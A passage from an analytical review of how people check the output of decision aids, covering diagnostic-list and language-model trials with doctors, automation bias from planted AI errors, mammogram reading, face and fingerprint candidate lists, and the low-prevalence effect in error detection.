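Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021), in *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?*, later analysed the notes from these consultations. With the usual software, 71% of what GPs recorded related to their final diagnosis, compared with 63% with the new system. They recorded about six unrelated items per consultation with the new system, up from fewer than four. They may have explored more possibilities, or they may have explored the same ones and written more of them down, because the system made recording easier and most of them had previously written their notes only at the end of the consultation.

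### The search for a mechanism

Three online experiments with British family doctors, published in 2022, tested how an early list of diagnoses affects a doctor's thinking. The researchers expected the list to make doctors less certain of their first idea, so that they would look for more information, judge it more evenly and change their minds more often.

In the first experiment, 194 doctors each read two cases, one with a list and one without. They gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10, then received ambiguous new information. Certainty fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it, and doctors changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it. Neither difference was significant.

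The second experiment, with 248 doctors, used a shorter list of 12 diagnoses and let doctors request up to seven further facts designed to be neutral, such as a normal heart tracing. Doctors requested 4.4 facts on average with the list and 4.2 without, which was again not a significant difference. Doctors who had seen the list rated the neutral facts as more supportive of their own first diagnosis, by about 0.4 points out of 10. This difference was significant, but in the wrong direction.

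Since the list usually included that diagnosis, the researchers suspected that doctors were reading it as confirmation. In the third experiment, they gave new doctors a list without the most likely diagnosis. They then compared the doctors who had given that diagnosis with those who had given it in the second experiment. The odds of changing their minds were about twice as high when their diagnosis was missing from the list as when it was included (odds ratio 2.14, 1.14 to 4.03). Doctors who saw their diagnosis on the list also became more confident in it and found the neutral facts more supportive, but these differences were not significant. Doctors whose diagnosis was missing changed their minds about as often as doctors with no list.

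These results suggest that a list can make doctors stick with their first idea, but they do not show that it made anyone less accurate. The new facts gave doctors no good reason to abandon the most likely diagnosis, so keeping it was not an error. The third experiment also compared separate samples of doctors, who were not randomly assigned to one list or the other.

The three experiments are also a poor test of why the early list worked, because doctors typed in a diagnosis and rated their certainty before they saw the list. The early group in the original trials had not committed to a diagnosis when they saw theirs, so in this respect the experiments were closer to the late condition, which had shown little benefit. The researchers acknowledge that stating a diagnosis and a level of confidence may have made doctors less willing to change their minds. They also point out that the doctors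 were only moderately certain to begin with, so a list could not reduce their certainty much, and that the doctors could request only seven facts, whereas GPs in the original trials asked about 19 questions per case.

### When a late list helps

A separate Canadian team found that lists given late can work. In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) had 190 medical students, trainee doctors and practising physicians work through 16 written cases with Isabel, a program that turns a few symptoms into a list of diagnoses. Half used it when they knew only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the rest used it after reading the whole case. Everyone wrote down as many diagnoses as they thought relevant.

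The doctors' final diagnoses included the right one in 25% of cases in the early group and 30% in the late group. The late group had reached 21% on the same full case before opening Isabel. Both uses seem to have helped, the late one slightly more. No doctors reconsidered the case without Isabel, so some of the late group's gain may come from thinking again.

This result seems to contradict the trials with family doctors, but the task differed in ways that fit the original explanation. All participants read the same full case, so an early suggestion could not lead them to ask better questions. They could also add a diagnosis to their list without giving up the one they favoured, whereas in the earlier trials a late list helped only if doctors abandoned an answer they had already given. Participants who used Isabel late could also enter more symptoms, which probably improved its coverage.

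Two randomised trials found that giving doctors the list early raises their accuracy, but it is less clear why. There is little evidence that the early list works by making doctors doubt themselves. It may bring to mind a diagnosis they would have missed, or change which questions they ask, but no experiment has separated these possibilities. The late list plausibly failed because doctors had already committed to a single answer. The order in which doctor and machine answer has since become an issue in trials with language models too.

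### A list without the right diagnosis

The English and Greek trials tested only lists that contained the right diagnosis. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) also tested a list that sometimes omitted it. They had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated emergency patients who were short of breath. Some students worked without help, and some were told to write down every diagnosis they considered. A third group got the same instructions and, before the first case, a list of 17 diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis for three of the six patients, and the researchers warned students that it might not always include it.

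| | No help | Instructions only | List with the right diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among those written down | – | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Final diagnosis right | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Average confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Average time per case (minutes) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |

Doctors scored 26 points higher with the list than with no help when it contained the right diagnosis, and 6 points lower when it did not, though the loss was not statistically significant. The break-even coverage, meaning how often the list must contain the right diagnosis for the gains to offset the losses, is therefore 6/32, or 19%. It rises to 58% under the more cautious assumption of an 11-point gain and a 15-point loss, the unfavourable ends of the confidence intervals.

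The first two rows of the table suggest that the loss came mainly when students chose a final answer. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis still thought of it almost as often as those with instructions only (66% against 69%). But assuming they chose their final answers from what they had written down, they picked the right diagnosis in only about 65% of the cases where they had thought of it, against 77% for those with instructions only and 84% for those whose list included it. A diagnosis may look less plausible when an official-looking list omits it, but with only 29 students in the list group, this is only a hint.

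The effect on confidence is clearer. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were significantly more confident than students with no help, although they were right slightly less often. A doctor who feels surer has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague, so an incomplete list could do harm beyond any drop in the number of correct diagnoses.

Real lists sometimes omit the right diagnosis. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the plan for a trial in emergency departments, cites a pooled accuracy of 89% for Isabel's suggestions. If an early list with that coverage gave GPs the English trial's gain of 6 points whenever it included the right diagnosis, they would have to do about 49 points worse in the remaining cases to cancel the benefit, which seems very unlikely. But a list drawn up before the doctor has asked anything is based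 on less information and may well fall short of 89%. At 50% coverage, a loss of 6 points in the remaining cases would cancel the gain.

The diagnoses missing from a list may also be the ones doctors most need to see. A short list that favours common illnesses could have high coverage and still omit the rare and dangerous ones, which a busy GP is least likely to think of herself.

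## Doctors shown AI diagnoses, right and wrong

Kämmer and colleagues decided in advance which diagnoses their list would omit. When a language model generates the list, its coverage depends on how difficult the case is for the model. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, measured that coverage on very hard cases and recorded what doctors did with the suggestions. Their model, AMIE, was a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on medical questions, conversations and records. Newer models have since overtaken it, but how doctors used its suggestions is still informative.

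The 302 cases came from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty American specialists in internal medicine worked in pairs, and both members of a pair read the same cases. Each doctor first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and medical reference works. The other revised theirs using AMIE, and could also use those resources but rarely did. Specialists who knew the answers, but not where each list came from, judged whether each list included the right diagnosis.

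| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis at the top |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 59% | 29% |
| Doctors alone | 34% | 16% |
| Doctors with search | 44% | 24% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 52% | 25% |

With AMIE, doctors included the right diagnosis on 7% more of their lists than with search, but ranked it first on only 1% more. AMIE brought diagnoses to doctors' attention but was little better than search at helping them choose. The lists written with AMIE were also slightly longer, averaging 7.6 diagnoses rather than 6.9, which gave them more chances to include the right one.

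After doctors used AMIE, their lists gained the right diagnosis in 73 cases and lost it in 11. With search, they gained it in 37 and lost it in 12. The final scores imply that the AMIE group had started with the right diagnosis in 94 cases, so they dropped it in 12% of them. The search group dropped it in 11% of theirs. AMIE therefore doesn't seem to have led doctors to drop right answers any more than search did. But this is a lenient test, because the lists had room for ten diagnoses and a doctor could add a wrong one without removing the right one.

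The same numbers show that doctors passed over right candidates. AMIE's own list included the right diagnosis in 177 cases, and the doctors' final lists did so in 156. In at least 21 cases, then, AMIE had the answer and the doctor's final list did not. That minimum assumes that AMIE had also found every diagnosis the doctors got right. If its successes had been unrelated to theirs, it would have had the answer in about 122 of the 208 cases they had missed at first, and they would have passed over about 50 of those. (Doctors put their own questions to AMIE, so the suggestions they saw may have differed somewhat from the list that the specialists scored.)

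Interviews with the doctors suggested three reasons. They tended to stick to their first lists, and the researchers note that having to write one down may have encouraged this. Some doctors also noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions that the evidence didn't support. And AMIE did not make clear when it was unsure, so the doctors could not easily tell which suggestions to trust.

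### Who answers first

Even a model that is much more accurate than doctors does not necessarily help them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues proposed that doctors had written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but tested neither explanation.

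Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases and scoring but gave doctors a version of GPT-4 with a prewritten prompt. It analysed the case, compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, pointed out disagreements and criticised both sets. Of the 70 American doctors who took part, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised their answers.

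Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI answered second and 85% when it answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%, higher than either arrangement. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

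That fits the family-doctor trials, in which only the early list clearly helped, but here late advice also helped, raising the score for the final diagnosis and next steps by 14.9 points. These doctors got a critique of their own answer along with the alternatives, which may have made it easier to see why they should change it. However, nobody revised their answers without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking another look.

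This part of the score ran from 0 to 4 points. It rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of all cases) after doctors who had first answered alone saw the AI's answer. Eleven of the falls were by one point, whereas 29 of the rises were by two or more. In total, these doctors gained 102 points and lost 13. Gains and losses can't be counted this way for the doctors who saw the AI's answer first, because they never answered alone.

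Letting the doctor go first had the unexpected drawback of anchoring the AI to the doctor's answers. The prompt told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the AI had already received them. Everett and colleagues compared 29 of the AI's analyses from each group with the doctors' own lists. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared among the AI's suggestions in 48% of cases when the AI had received them beforehand, and in 3% when it had not.

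The sample covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers looked for the effect after noticing it in the transcripts, but the difference is very large. A doctor who sees the AI list her own three diagnoses will feel more confident, even though the AI may be doing little more than repeating what she told it. She can avoid this by writing down her answer but not showing it to the AI until it has produced its own.

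Showing the AI's suggestion first has the more familiar risk of deference. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Deference can raise scores when the AI averages 87% and the doctors 75%, so the AI-first group's good results don't show that its doctors could spot errors well. Testing that requires cases in which the AI is wrong.

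### Planted errors

Good models rarely make such errors on textbook-style cases, so Qazi and colleagues inserted them deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, but according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted them.

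Doctors averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% when the recommendations for half of the cases contained errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which their leading diagnosis was right fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. If the errors had no effect on the three cases without them, doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each case with an error.

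This is a comparison of wrong advice with right advice, however, and nobody in the trial worked without advice. In terms of the break-even formula, the 28 points are G + L, the gain from right advice plus the loss from wrong advice. To separate them, one needs the score U that doctors would have got alone. If R is their score with right advice and W their score with wrong advice, then G = R − U and L = U − W, and the break-even share is

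(U − W)/(R − W)

Here R is about 85% and W is about 57%. If the doctors would have scored 75% alone, as the American doctors did in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the advice would have to be right in 64% of cases to help overall. If they would have scored 60% alone, it would have to be right in only 11% of cases.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial of doctors in Pakistan trained to use AI, did include a group without it. Doctors averaged 42.6% with ordinary resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. Taking 42.6% as the unaided score, U, would mean that even wrong advice was better than none, which is hard to believe. The scores are probably not comparable, since doctors with AI did much better in one trial than in the other. Qazi and colleagues showed that wrong advice is much worse than right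 advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to the trial on different grounds, arguing that the 14-point loss shows the effect of misinformation, not a bias specific to advice from machines. A doctor might do just as badly after reading the same errors in a colleague's note. Gaube and colleagues had tested this in 2021 by giving doctors identical wrong advice and varying only whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent either way.

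The objection therefore seems right about the cause, although that experiment tested short pieces of advice rather than a chatbot's fluent explanations. But the errors are just as harmful whatever their cause. Doctors who had taken a course on AI and were free to ignore the recommendations still missed many of the mistakes, which matters if their review is supposed to be the safeguard. A faulty model can also mislead thousands of doctors with the same error, far more than a mistaken colleague could. It is unknown whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group.

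Planted errors may overstate the harm in another way. A model's natural errors tend to occur in hard cases, which doctors often get wrong anyway. If researchers plant an error in an easy case, it can mislead a doctor who would otherwise have got the answer right.

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light and based on the average judgment of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (1.4 to 13.9). The result is promising, but other models can probably spot a deliberate error more easily than a natural one, which they may well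 make themselves. A green light could then make doctors more likely to accept the error.

### Mammograms

Radiologists who read mammograms assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious it looks. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez also reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them themselves. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

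| Radiologists | Right grade when the suggestion was right | Right grade when it was wrong | Average over the 40 mammograms | Break-even share if they scored 70% alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 84% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 80% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 67% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Like Qazi and colleagues, Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the break-even shares depend on an assumption about how well radiologists would have done alone. The assumed score of 70% is only for illustration, and very experienced readers would probably score higher alone than inexperienced ones. Even without that assumption, the table shows that suggestions that were right 70% of the time would have helped the inexperienced radiologists overall only if they would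 have scored below 62% alone.

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. Very experienced radiologists gave the right grade more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but even they gave the wrong grade in more than half of those cases.

An AI system can also mislead by failing to flag something. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This is a direct comparison with unaided work, and L is about 32 points. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong, and an incomplete list of diagnoses might do similar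 harm.

AI support can help overall even if doctors do much worse when it is wrong, provided such cases are rare enough. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so the programme did not miss more cancers. The trial tested the whole programme and can't show how readers responded to individual prompts, but it does show that the steep losses in the laboratory, where 30% of suggestions were wrong, do not predict the net effect of a good system in practice.

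### Novices and specialists

A good list of suggested diagnoses can help a doctor more when she knows less about the disease, but a bad list is then harder for her to reject. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied both effects in rare blood diseases. They recruited 28 doctors at a large Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels of seniority, from those who had just finished their residency to consultant haematologists. Each doctor diagnosed five patients three times: first from their admission records, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

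The suggestions significantly improved the scores of the recent residents and of senior doctors from other specialties. The haematologists, who had done well from the start, did not improve significantly. Before seeing the suggestions, the two less experienced groups scored significantly below the haematologists. Afterwards, no groups differed significantly, but with only seven doctors in each, this doesn't prove that the suggestions made them equal.

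When the list omitted the right diagnosis, doctors' scores usually stayed the same or fell. The odds of this were about 46 times as high as with a list that included it, though the confidence interval ran from 6 to more than 5,800. This odds ratio combines unchanged scores with lower ones. A list without the answer is unlikely to improve a diagnosis, and a doctor who sensibly ignores it counts as "unchanged". The ratio therefore doesn't show how often a bad list led a doctor to abandon a right answer, which is needed to calculate L.

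Doctors rated the incomplete lists poorly, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so their ratings are no evidence that they could have spotted a bad list beforehand.

Lists are also less likely to contain the right diagnosis in the cases doctors find hardest. In a separate analysis of 158 admission records, Yu and colleagues found that the models did better on patients whom the admitting doctors had diagnosed well. The best model included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions for 70% of patients, but all the models did poorly on four diseases whose records contained fewer telling details. This overlap between human and AI errors reduces both G and L.

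### A bare answer, a list or an argument

Doctors in the blood-disease study saw the model's reasoning after its list, when they had already answered twice. The reasoning did not significantly improve their diagnoses or undo the effect of an incomplete list. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested showing radiologists the reasoning together with the answer. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

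Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often (5.3 to 19.2) than those working alone. The gains from a bare answer (5.0 points) and from a list (2.5 points) were not significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise when the model is wrong.

Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI support only part of that conclusion. The table uses cases in which the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong. For the lists, it counts only agreement with the top suggestion.

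| Output | AI's accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% | 1.8 |
| List of five | 65% (top suggestion) | 87.7% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% | 1.8 |

The d′ values in the last column are rough because they count agreement as acceptance, and radiologists would have made some of those diagnoses anyway. By these figures, radiologists given a list were much worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, while those given step-by-step reasoning did no better than those given a bare answer. Part of the reasoning group's higher accuracy may instead come from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it had to reason step by step.

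In a further analysis, Spitzer and colleagues included only cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists were then right 94% of the time with reasoning, 96% with a list and 90% with a bare answer, and the advantage of reasoning disappeared. However, this analysis excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most. Another analysis adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right, and the reasoning group still did better, so the explanations themselves may have had an effect.

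Lists had a poor result here, even though a list had helped the family doctors. But the study used only 20 cases, and GPT-4's top suggestion was wrong in seven of them, so a few tempting errors could account for much of the agreement with wrong diagnoses. Also, the family doctors' list didn't indicate which diagnosis was right, whereas the radiologists saw five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a reason for each, and could take the top one as the AI's answer.

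## Officers checking candidate lists from face and fingerprint searches

Passport offices and police forces also ask people to check ranked lists, of faces or fingerprints. The officer starts with a probe, an image of the person she wants to identify, such as the photo on a new passport application. Face recognition software converts the probe into a few hundred numbers, compares them with the numbers for every image in a database and returns the few closest images. Fingerprint software does much the same with a map of the points where ridges end or fork. The officer then decides whether any candidate comes from the same person as the probe. The check seems easy because she can look at the images side by side and doesn't have to remember anything.

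Checking a candidate list is hard because the software selects even the wrong candidates for their resemblance to the probe. Suppose that one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like an applicant to fool an officer. A database of 10,000 people probably contains no such stranger, but a database of a million contains about ten, and the software will put them near the top of the list. A bigger database is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains closer look-alikes. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* makes this point about fingerprint databases, some of which hold tens of millions of prints.

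In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, after a database search. The later review attributed the mistake to both confirmation bias and an unusual similarity between the prints, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023).

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a search that the Australian passport office runs to catch applicants who already have a passport in another name. For each applicant, the software listed the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photos. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photo of the applicant. For adults, these photos were nearly ten years old on average. In the other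 half, all eight faces were of other people.

In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer on 45% of lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. A student who had answered "not here" every time would have scored 50%.

The second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list and included passport staff. The 24 officers who routinely reviewed such lists scored 48%, the same as a comparison group of students and other untrained people. Seven specialist facial examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces in detail, scored 69%. The reviewers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average and checked about 60 lists a day, but officers with longer service were no more accurate. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

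A checker can make three kinds of error on these lists. If the applicant is on the list, she can miss him by saying he isn't, or misidentify him by choosing a stranger. If he isn't on it, she can make a false match by choosing someone anyway. At a passport office, a misidentification may draw attention to a fraudulent application, though for the wrong reason, but in a police search it points to an innocent person.

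When the right face was on the list, the examiners picked it 18 percentage points more often than the other groups and picked a wrong face 20 points less often. They wrongly chose no one about as often as the other groups did. When the right face was not on the list, they made false matches 25 points less often. Their criterion, meaning how readily they chose a face, did not differ significantly from that of the other groups, so they seem to have been better at telling similar faces apart, not just more reluctant to choose.

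### A good search and a weak checker

The software in these experiments had done well in a benchmark test, where it put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time when searching 1.6 million police mugshots. But a search succeeds only if the list includes the right person and the officer then picks him. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, put the share of target-present lists on which White and colleagues' participants chose correctly at 45%. The chance that the whole system finds someone is then

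0.90 × 0.45 = 0.41

Perfect software would raise this only to 45%, but a checker who picked the right face 80% of the time would raise it to 72%. White and colleagues likewise suggest halving the benchmark scores to estimate how the whole system performs.

The result is approximate because mugshots may be easier or harder to search than passport photos taken a decade apart, and face recognition has improved since the study. The researchers inserted the applicant's older photo whether or not the software would have found it. Photos the software finds are probably easier for people to match too, so the true figure may be somewhat above 41%.

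Lengthening the list can raise coverage, and some methods choose its length to guarantee a given coverage. But the checker then has more strangers to reject. Carragher and Hancock describe an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as lists grew. White, Towler and colleagues reported in evidence to the UK Parliament in 2021 that police searches with poor images sometimes return over 100 candidates (*Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*).

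### When the right person is not on the list

Participants in the passport experiment made a false match on about 55% of the lists that contained only strangers. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. With the same error rates, officers checking 400 applications would have a 41% chance of catching the one fraud and would wrongly flag about 220 honest applicants. No passport office could work like that, so officers at work presumably want much more evidence before they report a match, and will therefore miss more real matches.

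Fingerprint examiners do have such a strict criterion. Gibb and Riemen cite an FBI study in which examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of cases and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5%. These rates give only approximate values, a d′ of 4.5 and a c of +0.8, because examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive. For palm prints, *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* gives corresponding error rates of 0.7% and 9.5%.

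When false matches are common, the choice of denominator can make a system look very good or very bad. In London's trials of live face recognition, the Metropolitan Police reported a false-positive rate of 0.1%, counting everyone who passed the cameras. Researchers at the University of Essex counted only the people the software had flagged and reported 80%. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the 80% figure, since she sees only flagged people. That figure would make q 20% in the break-even formula.

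Police line-ups have a similar problem. When the culprit is absent, witnesses tend to pick whoever looks most like him. People make the same kind of mistake even when they have both photos in front of them and don't have to rely on memory. In an early experiment by Vicki Bruce and colleagues, people looked for a face among ten high-quality photos taken within minutes of the target photo and made errors 30% of the time.

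In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 online volunteers two simulated facial recognition searches. In each search, the volunteers compared a surveillance photo of a criminal with three candidates, all presumably innocent. They could answer "none of them", but 74% picked someone in one search and 57% in the other.

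Stewart and Kukucka recommend borrowing two precautions from line-ups: reminding officers that the culprit may be absent, and showing candidates one at a time so that officers can't simply choose the closest likeness. A line-up also includes people the police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them has clearly made a mistake. But everyone on a search list is a possible suspect, so no choice is obviously wrong. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who had died before the crime to the list, which would also let a police force estimate how often its officers pick the wrong person.

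### Scores, order and verdicts

The software's ranking can also influence the person who checks the results. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues ran fingerprint searches and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

In one of their own searches, Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 to the three candidates. On a scale from 1 to 7, volunteers rated the candidate with the highest score as more similar to the criminal (4.2) than those with the middle (3.6) and lowest (3.2) scores. But the scores made no difference to whom they picked. Among the volunteers who chose someone, the three candidates received 35%, 32% and 34% of the choices.

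In the other search, each candidate came with a randomly assigned piece of background information. Of the volunteers who picked someone, 51% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, 26% the man who was in prison at the time and 23% the man who had served in the military. It is unclear why background affected the choice when scores did not. A criminal record may be more persuasive than a number, but the faces were also all White in the first search and all Black in the second, and most volunteers were White. Many volunteers also paid little attention, since only 14% made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen.

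The most cautious remedy is to hide the scores, shuffle the candidates and remove any background information. Officers could instead record a decision before seeing the scores, then log any change. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch police already keep names and most case details from fingerprint examiners. When one examiner reports a hit, two others check it independently, and if they disagree the case can go to three more examiners. The force is also considering hiding scores and shuffling lists.

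Gibb and Riemen warn that if 95% of hits are at the top of the list, examiners may skip the candidates lower down. Shuffling the list could prevent this, but it would also remove a very good clue about where to look. It seems best to withhold the ranking until the examiner has decided, and then use it. Her judgment and the system's score are then separate pieces of evidence, and Carragher and Hancock report that averaging independent human and machine judgments can be more accurate than relying on either alone.

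Their own experiments tested the effect of seeing the machine's answer first. In one, 53 people judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person, first without help and then with "same" or "different" labels from a simulated system. They knew the system was right 97.6% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, still far below the system's.

Accuracy rose by an average of about 9 points on pairs that the system labelled correctly and fell by about 10 on those it labelled wrongly, although only four pairs in the experiment had wrong labels. Labels therefore improve accuracy overall if slightly more than half of them are correct, and this system was accurate enough that they almost always helped. But people overruled many correct labels and accepted some wrong ones, so their final answers were less accurate than the system's. In a later experiment, the system mislabelled only easy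 pairs, each of which at least 89% of people judged correctly on their own, but participants still often failed to correct it.

### Rare targets

In the passport experiments, the lists included the right person half the time, whereas real matches are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that reducing the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1% raised people's miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and have since found it in simulated baggage checks, mammogram readings and searches for road hazards.

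*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people used a much stricter criterion for reporting one (g = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. Professionals' criteria shifted about as much as novices'. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

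The checker from earlier with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of non-targets. If c rises to +0.5, she misses 31% of targets but raises false alarms on only 7% of non-targets. When 1% of cases contain a target, this reduces her total errors from 16% of cases to about 7%. A stricter criterion is therefore sensible if all errors count equally, but it makes her miss nearly twice as many targets.

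For someone checking the output of an accurate AI system, errors are the rare target. Going by Wolfe's figures, the checker may miss a larger share of them as the system improves. If the system is wrong half the time and she misses 7% of its errors, 3.5% of its answers are undetected errors. If it is wrong 1% of the time and she misses 30% of its errors, that falls to 0.3%. The better system is still much safer, but about four times as many errors get through as would if she still missed only 7%.

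Identity checks, where the photo usually matches, provide closer evidence. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) had people compare faces with ID cards when 80%, 50% or 20% of the cards belonged to someone else. When such cards were less common, people accepted a larger share of them. The effect was greater when the two photos of the same person differed more, as they do when an ID is several years old.

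Feedback after each decision also made the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found the same across studies of visual search. This is probably because repeatedly being told "correct, nothing there" teaches people how rare targets are. Feedback can improve face matching in other settings, so its value may depend on whether people get it on a balanced set of cases or on a long run of similar ones. A stricter criterion may not fully explain the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to lapses of attention.

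The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered 50 displays with known targets among 250 ordinary ones. People found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback. But when people searched for both Ts and Os, adding more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter.

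Airport security already uses a version of this method, adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Becker's results suggest that the planted weapons must resemble the real ones. The rarest kinds are also the easiest to miss. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Planting common AI errors might therefore do little to help people find an unusual one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

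### Training, selection and pooling

The examiners' 21-point lead over ordinary passport reviewers suggests that people can get much better at checking faces, but it doesn't show how. The examiners had more training, worked with other specialists and may have chosen the job because they were good at it. White and colleagues told Parliament that some training methods help a little, commercial courses are often ineffective even when trainees like them, and selecting talented people helps more.

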